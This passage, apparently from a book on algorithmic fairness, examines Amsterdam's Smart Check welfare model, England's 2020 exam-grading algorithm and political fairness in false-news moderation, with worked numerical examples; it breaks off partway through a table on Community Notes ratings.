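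The city also tested its caseworkers and found nearly the opposite pattern. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. So the model had not simply copied the existing process, and it would have made things worse for migrants.

The project team knew that the city would cancel Smart Check if they could not correct the bias. They used reweighting, which makes the learning algorithm count some training records as more than one case and others as less than one. Suppose, for example, that the training data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of whom are labelled "investigation-worthy", and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of whom have that label.

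The first step is to work out how many people in each group would have the label if it had nothing to do with nationality. Across both groups 100 of 200 people have it, so the answer is 50 in each. The second step is to give each record a weight equal to that number divided by the actual one:

| | Actual number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 50 / 40 = 1.25 | 50 |
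| Western, not investigation-worthy | 60 | 50 / 60 = 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 50 / 60 = 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 40 | 50 / 40 = 1.25 | 50 |

The third step is to retrain the model on the weighted records, in which nationality no longer predicts the label. A feature that had helped the model only because it was more common among migrants no longer helps, but the model can still use features that separate good applications from bad ones within each group. Amsterdam changed the weights of its four groups in the same directions as in the table. The model still did not use nationality, but the city had to know people's nationality to train it.

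On the earlier applications, reweighting made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, as the city wanted, and did the same for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved a closer look.

The city had corrected only for nationality, and the bias against men remained. Full-time parents fared worse than before. The first version already had a higher false positive rate for them than for people without children, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened the gap. The city missed this because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that equal treatment of migrants on average does not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or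 of migrant women in particular neighbourhoods, and that each finer division is harder to check.

### Whether one measure must get worse

Reweighting also widened the gap in false discovery rates. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were already correct more often than flags on Dutch applicants. When a model is changed to flag fewer non-Dutch applicants, it will usually drop the weakest cases first, so the remaining flags will be correct even more often.

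Lighthouse Reports draws a much stronger conclusion, that where base rates differ, reducing bias by one definition is "mathematically guaranteed" to increase it by another. The theorems from the dispute over court scores rule out closing every gap at once, but they do not show that narrowing one gap must widen another when none of them is zero to begin with.

The city's own figures provide a counterexample. Suppose Amsterdam had kept its first model and cancelled one in five of the flags on non-Dutch applicants at random. The gaps between the two groups, in percentage points, would have changed as follows:

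| | Gap in the first model | Gap after cancelling a fifth of non-Dutch flags |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 7.9 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.2 |
| False negative rate | 14.8 | 3.0 |

Four gaps narrow and the fifth stays the same, because cancelling flags at random removes the same share of correct and incorrect ones. The city would miss more cases, losing about seven correct flags for every 100 non-Dutch applicants. It would also treat people with the same score differently because of their nationality, which few courts would accept. Nobody should adopt the scheme, but it shows that the trade-off here was partly between fairness and detection, not just between different kinds of fairness.

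A better model could avoid even that trade-off. If the city had found a feature that distinguished honest mistakes from serious ones among non-Dutch applicants, it could have reduced the number of them it wrongly flagged without losing correct flags. The reporters are correct that reweighting made some things worse in Amsterdam. This resulted from applying this method to this model, and the city could have discovered it only by measuring. The harm to parents is also an empirical finding, since no theorem connects how a model treats migrants with how it treats parents.

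### The 2023 pilot

Satisfied with the reweighted model, the city piloted it on new applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the city's register entry gives April to July. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The bias reversed, and Smart Check was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also failed at its main task. The city investigated more people than before, and the applications the model flagged were about as likely to deserve investigation as those caseworkers had flagged.

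The comparison with caseworkers is weak because sources disagree about whether they and the model screened the same applications. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed the same applications alongside the model. But Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced human screening, which left the city unable to compare the two on the same files. If so, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' performance in an earlier period.

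Much of the extra work came from the threshold. If a model gives accurate probabilities for data in which half the cases are positive, but the city uses it where only 7% are, each score's odds must be multiplied by 7/93 to correct for the difference. That is the odds of a positive case in the new population (in the training data those odds were 1). A score of 0.56 has odds of 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27, which the correction reduces to 0.096, a probability of about 9%. To flag only applications with at least a 56% chance of being worth investigating, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

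The true correction was probably smaller, because caseworkers miss some applications that deserve investigation and the real base rate may be above 7%. But the threshold was clearly too low. Lighthouse Reports also concludes this, and adds that the city could easily have raised it. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations and wrong flags, but it could not have made the model better at telling good applications from bad.

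A low threshold also doesn't explain why the bias changed direction. Chance may have played a part. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% difference would then mean that it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men instead, chance would produce a difference of 22% or more less than 4% of the time.

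Another possible cause is that the 2023 applicants differed from those in the training data. Reweighting cancels the link between nationality and the label in the old records. If that link was weaker among new applicants, the same weights would overcorrect and shift errors onto Dutch nationals. The labels could also be the cause. The pilot wrongly flagged more women and Dutch nationals, the same pattern the city had found among its caseworkers, and in both cases city staff judged which flags were wrong. None of these explanations has been established.

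Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he "would have found it very difficult to justify" a model with such a bias. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, although it had only a rough idea of the staff time involved.

### The objection from welfare recipients

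The city had consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and Deloitte, and all three approved the project. It had also consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who speak for them, which did not approve it.

Officials first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. They used fewer features and dropped age in response to the council's comments, but the council still objected after two more meetings. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That figure fits the city's numbers, since caseworkers flagged about 7% of applications for investigation and more than half of those investigations found nothing.

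The city went ahead. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes the council's part in the project as "valuable input", which is true of the features but leaves out its main advice. Elected city council members had even less influence. They learned of the pilot in the month it was due to start, and Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said they were "being informed" and had no vote.

The council's objection did not depend on which fairness measure the city chose. A model with equal false positive shares would still have scored every applicant for suspicion, and recipients doubted this would help them. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, agreed that the existing system was also discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind living costs and with the constant demand for paperwork. De Zwart suggested an algorithm that would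 look for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a tool could use much the same methods with a different target, and a false positive would do far less harm.

City officials disagreed. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council was too emotional ever to agree and that its members feared another scandal. He and some colleagues wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping the pilot meant going back to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured but not corrected.

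Berkers has a point, because the city held Smart Check to a standard that it did not apply to its staff, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. But dropping the model was still reasonable, because it was supposed to reduce the number of investigations and target them better, and it did neither. Even an unbiased version would have failed the people it was supposed to spare if it had sent investigators to more homes. The stronger criticism is that the city dropped the model without addressing the caseworkers' bias. Bodaar later said that the city would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again.

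### The limits of the audit, and Rotterdam

European data protection law barred Amsterdam from giving reporters records of individual applicants. Instead, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the reporters wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city sent back totals for each group. The totals covered eight demographic divisions, three sets of data, and the model before and after reweighting.

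The reporters had to trust the city's numbers, though they saw no sign of tampering and the results mostly matched internal reports. More seriously, the city could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding could explain. The overall pattern was the same, but the small differences between groups after reweighting, which the city counted as success, deserve less confidence than the large differences before it.

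Amsterdam was trying to avoid what happened in Rotterdam, where the consultancy Accenture built a model that gave risk scores to people already receiving welfare. Rotterdam officials used the scores from 2017 to 2021, according to the project page *rotterdam risk score*, and investigated the people with the highest ones. Lighthouse Reports examined the model in detail and found that it took account of mental health history, relationships and languages spoken. The model appeared to discriminate by gender and by skill in Dutch, which can be a proxy for ethnicity.

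Rotterdam told the reporters that it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often. Amsterdam released its code and documents as soon as Lighthouse Reports asked. In other investigations, the reporters spent more than a year trying to get such material, and Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, writes that Rotterdam handed over key information by accident. Amsterdam's testing stopped an unfair model within months, before most of the city's applicants had encountered it, although it did not produce a fair one.

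### What the EU AI Act requires

A new Smart Check would count as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk. The law's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58*, this is because applicants typically depend on these benefits and are in a weak position relative to the authority.

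The European Commission's *Essential Services* classifies a tool that flags benefit applications for a human to investigate as high-risk, because a flag can lead to delay or refusal. Under these guidelines, a city could not avoid that classification by arguing that its model only suggests whom to investigate and never decides who is eligible. The guidelines were still a draft for consultation when the law firm McCann FitzGerald reviewed them in its *Essential Services Spotlight*.

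The duties for such systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards are late. A system already in use by then is covered straight away only if its design changes significantly, but public authorities must bring all their older systems into line by 2 August 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published one of the standards by that month.

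Amsterdam both built and used its model, so it would have had the duties of both a "provider" and a "deployer" under the Act. As a provider, it would have had to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and prevent or correct them. As a deployer, it would have had to assess the model's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the assessment must cover, among other things, the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight and a way to complain. The city would have had to send the results to the national supervisory authority. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, adds that public authorities must register the system in an EU database, and that people can demand an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that seriously harms them.

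Amsterdam had done much of this voluntarily. It carried out a human rights assessment, published an entry in the Dutch register, chose an explainable model and kept humans in charge of decisions. A duty to list the affected groups might have led it to check the model's effect on parents, a group it overlooked. But the Act does not specify which fairness measure a city should use, and it gives a body like the Participation Council no veto.

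The 2026 amendment also makes it easier to look for bias. Developers sometimes need sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find out whether a model disadvantages a group. The original Act let only providers of high-risk systems use such data for this. The new Article 4a, which already applies, extends the permission to deployers and covers other AI systems too. Anyone relying on it may use the data only where strictly necessary and when no other data would do, and must delete the data once the bias is corrected.

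## England's 2020 exam grades: a stable national distribution against individual fairness

In 2020, the pandemic closed schools in England to most pupils, and the government cancelled that summer's GCSE and A-level exams, which pupils take at about 16 and 18. England therefore couldn't return to its usual way of working, as Amsterdam's caseworkers could when the city dropped its model. The exams regulator, Ofqual, designed an algorithm to produce grades without exams. A-level grades run from A* down to E, with U for ungraded, and universities use them to choose among applicants. Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August, and the government abandoned the algorithm four days later.

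### From a ministerial instruction to a constraint

Gavin Williamson, then education secretary, considered postponing the exams, but he thought the public health outlook too uncertain and feared that late results would disrupt the next school year. In *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier* (2020), he told Ofqual's chief regulator to base grades on schools' judgements of their pupils and to standardise the results across schools. He said the distribution of grades should, as far as possible, follow "a similar profile to that in previous years".

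According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the regulator's first aim was to give pupils the grades they would most likely have achieved in the exams. Ofqual treated the minister's instruction as a constraint on the national total, and saw that the aim and the constraint could conflict. It thought that too low a grade would do a pupil far more harm than too high a one, which, by the cost rule for thresholds, is a reason to be lenient in doubtful cases. But leniency across the country would devalue the grades of pupils from 2019 and 2021, who would compete with the 2020 year group for places and jobs. Ofqual decided to hold national results roughly steady and to be lenient only in the details.

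For each subject, Ofqual asked schools for the grade each pupil would most likely have got and a ranking of the pupils from strongest to weakest. Earlier research suggested that about half of teachers' estimates are right, a third too high and a sixth too low. Teachers are better at ranking pupils, with a correlation of 0.76 to 0.85 between their estimates and actual grades. Ofqual therefore relied mainly on the rankings.

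### How the model calculated grades

For an A-level class of ordinary size, the calculation began with c, the share of the school's pupils in that subject over the previous three years who got a given grade or better. In an example Ofqual published, 38 of 89 pupils got at least a B, so c was 42.7%.

The next step allowed for a stronger or weaker year group. National records show how often pupils with similar GCSE results went on to get each A-level grade. If the school's earlier pupils had followed the national pattern, 38.3% of them would have got at least a B (p). For this year's pupils the figure is 43.7% (q). The model moved the school's past result by the difference, scaled down by r, the share of pupils with usable GCSE records, which is 0.89 here:

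P = c + r × (q − p) = 42.7% + 0.89 × (43.7% − 38.3%) = 47.5%.

The school has 35 pupils this year, and 47.5% of 35 is 16.6, so 17 of them get at least a B. Repeating this for every grade gives the school a fixed number of each, and the teachers' ranking determines who gets which. The top three pupils get an A*, the next five an A and the next nine a B. The pupil in 35th place, who has not sat an exam, gets a U.

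Finally, the exam boards converted each pupil's position into a notional mark and set national cut-offs so that each subject's results came close to a national prediction. This could change the grades of pupils near a boundary. A pupil's own GCSE results helped to set the class's allocation of grades, but did not affect the pupil's rank within the class. In a class of this size, the grades teachers submitted had no effect on the results.

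Small classes were different, because a handful of past results is a poor guide to the next handful. Ofqual measured size by the harmonic mean of this year's entry, n, and the entry in the earlier years, h:

m = 2 / (1/n + 1/h).

If m was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the model used only the statistical calculation. Between 5 and 15, it blended the two. A class of 8 with 24 predecessors has an m of 12, so the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − 12) / (15 − 5), or 30%.

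Ofqual expected this rule to push results up, since teachers tend to be optimistic. It considered marking larger classes down to compensate, but decided this would be unfair to the pupils in them, so it did not hold the national distribution strictly fixed.

### A strong pupil at a school without top grades

Suppose, with invented figures, that a school entered 75 pupils for a subject over the past three years and none got an A*. This year it enters 25. Ofqual's published table sorts pupils into ten bands by GCSE results. All the earlier pupils and 24 of the current ones are in the fifth band, where the chance of an A* is 0.5%. The other pupil is in the top band, where the chance is 36.1%. Her teachers rank her first and are certain she would have got an A*.

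The school's past share of A*s, c, is zero, and p is 0.5%. One exceptional pupil raises q to (24 × 0.5% + 36.1%) / 25 = 1.9%. If every pupil has a GCSE record, P is about 1.4%. In a class of 25, that is 0.36 of a pupil, which rounds to zero, so nobody gets an A*. Only a lower national cut-off in the final step could still give the exceptional pupil one.

If a second pupil from the top band replaced one of the others, the school's allocation would be 0.71 of a pupil, which rounds to one. The pupil ranked first would then get her A*, although her own work had not changed.

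Improving schools faced a similar problem, because the model ignored trends, which Ofqual said seldom last. Only 0.8% of schools and colleges had GCSE results that rose by more than the national average change in both 2015 and 2016. That is a sensible reason not to forecast improvement in general, but it doesn't help a pupil at a school that really had improved.

### Ofqual's tests

Ofqual tested the model by predicting the 2019 results from earlier data. Excluding schools with fewer than ten entrants, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the actual result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. At GCSE, at least 99% of predictions were within one grade in English language, English literature and mathematics, but only 12 of the 22 subjects tested exceeded 90%. GCSEs have more grades than A-levels, and Ofqual had fewer years of data for them.

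A margin of one grade is generous, since giving a B to every A-level candidate in England in 2019 would have been right to within one grade 68% of the time. The test also treated schools' rankings of their pupils as correct, so it shows how well the model would do with perfect rankings.

Ofqual also compared the chance of predicting a grade exactly with the chance that an ordinary examiner's marks lead to the same grade as a senior examiner's, and found similar ranges. But a second examiner can check for a marking error by rereading the pupil's script, and there was no script to reread when the model misjudged a pupil.

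To check for bias, Ofqual compared the gaps between groups in the 2020 calculated grades with those in earlier exam results. The table gives its estimates across 30 A-level subjects, in fractions of a grade, after allowing for GCSE results and other characteristics. A minus sign means the group named first did worse.

| | Exams in 2019 | Calculated grades in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Boys compared with girls | +0.11 | −0.01 |
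| Black pupils compared with white pupils | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Pupils eligible for free school meals compared with others | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Low compared with middle socio-economic status | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Pupils with special needs but no formal statement compared with pupils without special needs | +0.02 | −0.07 |

Most of these changes are small, and they do not all disadvantage the same kinds of pupil. Ofqual thought only the change for boys was large enough to matter, and attributed it to an earlier trend, since boys' lead had already shrunk from 0.16 to 0.11 between 2018 and 2019. That explanation is not entirely convincing, because the fall in 2020 was more than twice as large and came in the year teachers' rankings replaced exams.

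Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. This standard differs from statistical parity and error-rate parity because a model meets it by reproducing the gaps in earlier exam results. The standard is reasonable, since the target was the grade a pupil would have got in an exam. But group averages don't show unfairness to individuals such as the pupil in the invented example. If the model marks down an exceptional pupil at one poor school and marks up a weak pupil at another, the average for poor pupils stays the same.

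### Results day

The model did what ministers had asked. These are the shares of A-level entries in England at each level:

| | 2019 exams | Teachers' grades, 2020 | Calculated grades, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.7% | 13.9% | 8.9% |
| A or better | 25.2% | 37.7% | 27.6% |
| B or better | 51.1% | 64.9% | 53.8% |

To keep the national distribution of grades stable, Ofqual's model lowered 39.1% of teachers' grades, or about 281,000, and raised about 2%. Ofqual stressed that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teachers' own. But the model cut about 25,000 by two grades or more, and an applicant can lose a university place over a single grade.

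The small-class rule favoured some subjects heavily. In Latin, 72% of schools had few enough entrants to keep their teachers' grades in full, and the share of pupils getting an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above the statistical prediction. In music the figures were 69% and 17.5 points. In mathematics, only 9% of schools had so few entrants, and the share was 0.4 points above the prediction.

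The algorithm also favoured schools that teach in small groups, as independent schools often do. The share of grades at A or better rose from 43.9% to 48.6% at independent schools, from 19.8% to 21.8% at state comprehensives, and from 20.5% to 20.8% at sixth-form and further education colleges, which tend to have large classes. The rise at independent schools was larger in percentage points than the rise at comprehensives, but both shares grew by about a tenth. On these figures, pupils at the colleges had the strongest complaint.

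Scotland had gone through a similar row a week earlier. EdCentral reports that Helen MacNamara, then deputy cabinet secretary, later said she "could not believe" that England had repeated it. It also describes a furious backlash from parents, schools and pupils. Pupils protested in the streets. On 17 August Ofqual and Williamson announced that pupils would receive their teachers' grades. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains that, under the final rule, each pupil got the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

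### What a grade is supposed to measure

The case for the model is that people use grades to compare pupils across years and schools. A university choosing between applicants from 2019 and 2020 needs an A to mean about the same in both years. Schools differed in how they set grades in 2020. Some gave teachers the school's past results as a guide, or adjusted the grades afterwards to fit those results, while others did neither. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had imagined how each pupil would do on a good day. Without standardisation, a pupil at a cautious school would lose out to an equally able pupil at a generous one.

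Critics had warned of the opposite danger before results day. The released emails reported by Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021) include a warning that the method would judge students "on their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit". A more accurate forecast would not fully address this objection, because an exam gives pupils the chance to do better than anybody expected and the grade is based on what they wrote. The model used pupils' work only through the teachers' ranking, which could not raise the grades of the whole class.

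Williamson had also told Ofqual to limit appeals to whether the process had used the right data and applied it correctly. A pupil therefore could not appeal by presenting good work as evidence. People raise a similar procedural objection to risk scores used in court. Pupils could sit an exam in the autumn instead, but that would be too late for most of those hoping to start university that year.

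Keeping the national distribution stable does not in itself require a quota for each school. Exam boards use statistical predictions in ordinary years too, and usually set grade boundaries that keep national results close to what the year group's earlier attainment implies. But marks then decide each pupil's national standing, so a school that has never had an A* can get ten. In 2020 there was no current measure of pupils' work in each subject that could be compared between schools, so Ofqual used each school's past results instead. Comparable marks normally reconcile fairness between year groups with fairness to individuals, and without them the two conflicted badly.

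Ministers had also never made clear whether a stable national distribution or fairness to individual pupils mattered more. In March, Williamson had instructed Ofqual to protect the distribution. On results day, in *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier 13 August* (2020), he wrote that his "over-riding priority" had been for grades to reflect the work pupils had put in. If Ofqual had taken that as its main goal from the start, it would have had good reason to accept much more grade inflation.

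### What the teachers' grades changed

The reversal removed the school quotas and gave up the constraint of a stable national distribution. In *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP* (2020), Stacey, who was leading Ofqual by the end of the year, reported that the share of A-level entries graded A or A* had risen by 13 percentage points and the share of GCSE entries at grade 4 or above by 9. At A level, that is about 93,000 more top grades than the 2019 rate would have produced.

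The new grades were more generous, but not necessarily more accurate. If teachers predicted about half of grades correctly, as in earlier research, many pupils still had the wrong grade, though more often one that was too high. Schools that had held their grades down to match past results, the evidence Ofqual trusted most, had now disadvantaged their own pupils.

Pupils in the smallest classes gained little from the reversal because they already had their teachers' grades. Pupils in large classes caught up, which largely removed the advantage of being in a small class. The effect on gaps between rich and poor pupils is harder to judge. Research that Ofqual had reviewed suggested that teachers overestimate disadvantaged pupils more than others on average, but overestimate them less among high attainers. Reverting to teachers' grades may therefore have narrowed the average gap while doing less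 for able pupils from poor homes, who were at the centre of the protests. The effects in that research were generally small and varied by subject.

Once Ofqual had inflated the 2020 grades, fairness between year groups became a reason to keep grades high. Returning to the old standard in 2021 would have penalised pupils whose schooling the pandemic had also disrupted. In December 2020, Ofqual (2020) said it expected the 2021 results to look very similar to those of 2020, and that pupils would not need to know as much as in 2019 to get the same grade. The government later cancelled the 2021 exams too. Under the Department for Education's *Direction issued to Ofqual* (2021), teachers decided the grades from a range of evidence, and the share of top A-level grades rose again.

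The public inquiry into the pandemic took evidence on the episode in autumn 2025. Sir Jon Coles, who runs a large group of academy schools, said he had warned Williamson that nobody could accurately model the grades, and that trying to would cause "serious unfairness" to hundreds of thousands of young people. According to Tes, an education magazine, Coles said Williamson replied that Coles might be right but that it was too late to do anything. Williamson said he did not recall this, and blamed "groupthink" across the UK about the need for a standardised system. MacNamara gave evidence that the education department had known by July 2020 that the grades would be unfair. Boris Johnson, prime minister at the time, told the inquiry that the algorithm had not worked, according to the BBC.

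Coles's warning is compatible with Ofqual's test results. If 95% of roughly 718,000 A-level grades had been within one grade of the correct grade, about 36,000 would still have been wrong by two grades or more. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its seventh report, *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report*, in November 2026 and has yet to publish its findings on children and young people.

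## Removing false news: when neutral rules have unequal effects

Social media companies use classifiers to find posts that are probably false, which they may then remove, label or show to fewer people. In the United States, Republican politicians have long complained that this treats conservatives unfairly. A company that wants to be politically fair can apply the same rule to every post, or it can try to affect each political side equally. The second approach resembles the quotas that England's exam algorithm gave to schools, because it fixes each group's result before anyone looks at individual cases.

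### Why an accurate detector cannot do both

Suppose, with invented numbers, that supporters of party A and party B each publish 1,000 news posts, and that 100 of A's posts and 40 of B's are false. Suppose also that the company's detector never makes a mistake. The table compares using it on every post with three ways of removing the same number of posts from each side.

| | Removed from A | Removed from B | False posts left up | True posts removed |
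|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule for every post | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal effect, 40 each | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Equal effect, 70 each | 70 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Equal effect, 100 each | 100 | 100 | 0 | 60 |

If the company removes r posts from each side, with r between 40 and 100, it leaves up 100 − r falsehoods from A and removes r − 40 true posts from B. These errors always add up to 60, so the choice of r only affects how many are missed falsehoods and how many are true posts taken down.

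Equal effect is a form of statistical parity, so even a perfect detector of false news violates it if base rates differ between groups. The conflict over court scores, by contrast, would disappear if predictions were perfect.

The totals also can't show that a detector is neutral. A bad detector might also remove 100 posts from A and 40 from B, but 30 of the posts from A could be true. To tell the two detectors apart, the company has to check samples of posts from both sides, and somebody has to judge which are false.

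### A disputed fairness test at Facebook

In *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, Karen Hao (2021) reports that staff at Facebook, now Meta, disagreed over which of these aims counted as fairness. For this MIT Technology Review investigation, she interviewed executives and current and former employees, many of whom spoke anonymously. The article is mainly about how Facebook ranked posts to increase engagement, which the next section covers, but it also describes how staff vetted models that detect misinformation.

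Facebook's Responsible AI team built a tool called Fairness Flow, which measures how accurate a model is for different groups of users. The team's guidance offered four definitions of fairness. In its example about politics, if conservatives post a larger share of misinformation, as judged by public consensus, a fair model should flag a larger share of their posts. The same applies to liberals.

Members of the policy team under Joel Kaplan, Facebook's most senior Republican, reportedly did the opposite. After Republicans began complaining of bias in 2016, the team started reviewing how misinformation models affected users. Facebook attached about 200 traits to each user's profile, some of them estimated by other models. The reviewers used these traits to group users with largely conservative interests, then checked how a model would affect those users' posts. If it affected conservatives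 more than liberals, they stopped its launch and demanded a change. In one case they blocked a detector of false medical claims, although with it anti-vaccine campaigns had reached clearly fewer people. A former researcher told Hao that a model altered to meet this demand "would have literally no impact on the actual problem".

The account of the blocked detector comes from that one researcher, whom Hao does not name and whose work the policy team had reviewed. A spokesman for Kaplan's team denied that the team had made a habit of such interventions. He said that other newspapers had mischaracterised individual cases, and declined to comment on the record about retraining misinformation models. The magazine later corrected a line suggesting that Kaplan himself had used Fairness Flow. It stood by its report that members of his team had cited fairness when asking for models to be retrained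 in ways that contradicted the written guidance.

If the account is right, the policy team chose something like the row of the table with 40 removals each, and accepted the missed falsehoods. Looking at the effect on conservatives was reasonable, because a gap might reveal that the people who labelled the training data had been quicker to mark conservative posts as false. But the team was wrong to veto the model because of the gap instead of checking a sample of the flagged posts. According to Hao, fairness testing was largely optional at Facebook and nobody enforced the guidance, so a team with the power to block a launch could use its own definition of fairness.

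### Suspensions after the 2020 election

We could reasonably expect a neutral rule to affect both political sides equally if they shared false news equally often. Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues tested this assumption in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, published in Nature in October 2024. They started with 100,000 Twitter users who in October 2020 had shared hashtags about the US presidential election, and randomly selected 4,500 who had used #Trump2020 and 4,500 who had used #VoteBidenHarris2020. They recorded which news sites each person had linked to in the month before the election, then checked nine months later whether Twitter had suspended the account.

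In *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, Mosleh (2024) reports for the Oxford Internet Institute that by July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the users who had shared the Trump hashtag and 4.5% of those who had shared the Biden one. Based on these figures alone, a critic could accuse Twitter of treating Trump supporters more than four times as harshly as Biden supporters.

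The researchers then compared the news that the two groups had shared. They took the 20 most-shared sites in each of three categories (mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news) and had eight professional fact-checkers rate how trustworthy each site was. Because critics often accuse fact-checkers of leaning left, the researchers also asked a panel of 970 members of the public, balanced between Republicans and Democrats, according to *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* in the libertarian magazine Reason. The panel gave fairly high ratings to the New York Post and the Daily Mail as well as The New York Times, so it didn't simply mark down outlets popular with conservatives.

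By the panel's ratings, the median user of the Trump hashtag shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median user of the Biden hashtag. Trump supporters still shared far more low-quality links when the researchers used only the ratings from the panel's Republicans. The researchers found similar differences in seven other datasets from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments, which covered 2016 to 2023.

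This is good evidence that a neutral rule against low-quality news would have affected Trump supporters more, but it doesn't show that Twitter applied such a rule. The researchers did not know why Twitter had suspended each account, and some suspensions may have had nothing to do with news. The nine months included the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, after which Twitter removed many accounts that promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory. The similarity between the two ratios, 4.4 for suspensions and 4 for links, could be a coincidence. Mosleh and his colleagues accept that Twitter may have been biased. They argue that unequal suspensions are not evidence of bias by themselves, and that the same would be true if liberals had been suspended more.

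### Who decides what is false, and what to check

The balanced panel largely answers the objection that liberal experts decide what counts as misinformation. But the panel rated whole websites, and a site's quality is only a proxy for whether a given story is true. People may also distrust a site just because they have never heard of it. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, also point out that most studies look only at posts with links, which make up a small fraction of what people publish, and that in surveys asking people what they would share, the researchers choose the headlines.

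Even if checkers judge every post fairly, their choice of which posts to check can also create a gap, as uneven policing can in arrest records. If both sides publish the same number of false posts but checkers examine twice as large a share of side A's, side A will seem to publish twice as many false posts.

The finding may also not hold in other places or at other times. The researchers warn that people who post about politics differ from the wider public and that the pattern may change. Reason suggests, without giving figures, that people are tempted to share dubious explanations when their side loses an election, which would have affected Trump supporters in 2020 and Democrats after 2016. Studies it cites found that conservatives also shared more links to fake news sites during the 2016 campaign. The evidence from other countries is narrower. A survey experiment in 16 countries found that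 conservatives shared more false claims about COVID-19, and an analysis of politicians' tweets found a similar difference in the quality of news sources in the United States, Germany and the UK. Neither result is strong evidence about countries whose main political division is ethnic or religious.

Which side a neutral rule affects more also depends on what it prohibits. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* (Chang, Druckman and colleagues, 2025) examined how more than 13 million Twitter users shared about 1.3 million messages from members of Congress between 2009 and 2019. A standard classifier rated the messages that liberals shared as relatively more toxic. A neutral rule against abusive language might therefore affect liberals more.

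### Notes that need agreement between opponents

Twitter, now X, tried to avoid the dispute over fact-checkers by letting its users write the corrections. Members of the programme, now called Community Notes, can attach a short note to a misleading post, and other members rate whether the note is helpful. Majority rule originally decided which notes the public saw. In March 2022 the company replaced it with a "bridging" algorithm, which favours notes that people with different points of view rate as helpful. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) studied how members' ratings changed and conclude in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* that the switch reduced polarisation.

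The algorithm doesn't know anybody's party. It works out who tends to disagree with whom from their past ratings, by fitting a formula to all the ratings at once:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor).

The rater factor places each person on a scale, and people at opposite ends tend to disagree. The note factor measures how much a note divides them. The note intercept is the support left after the formula accounts for this division, and a note needs a high intercept to appear publicly.

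Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 left-leaning people (factor −1) and 20 right-leaning people (factor +1) rate two notes. The raters are all equally generous, and the baseline is 0.2.

| | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 72 of 80 = 90% | 56 of 80 = 70% |
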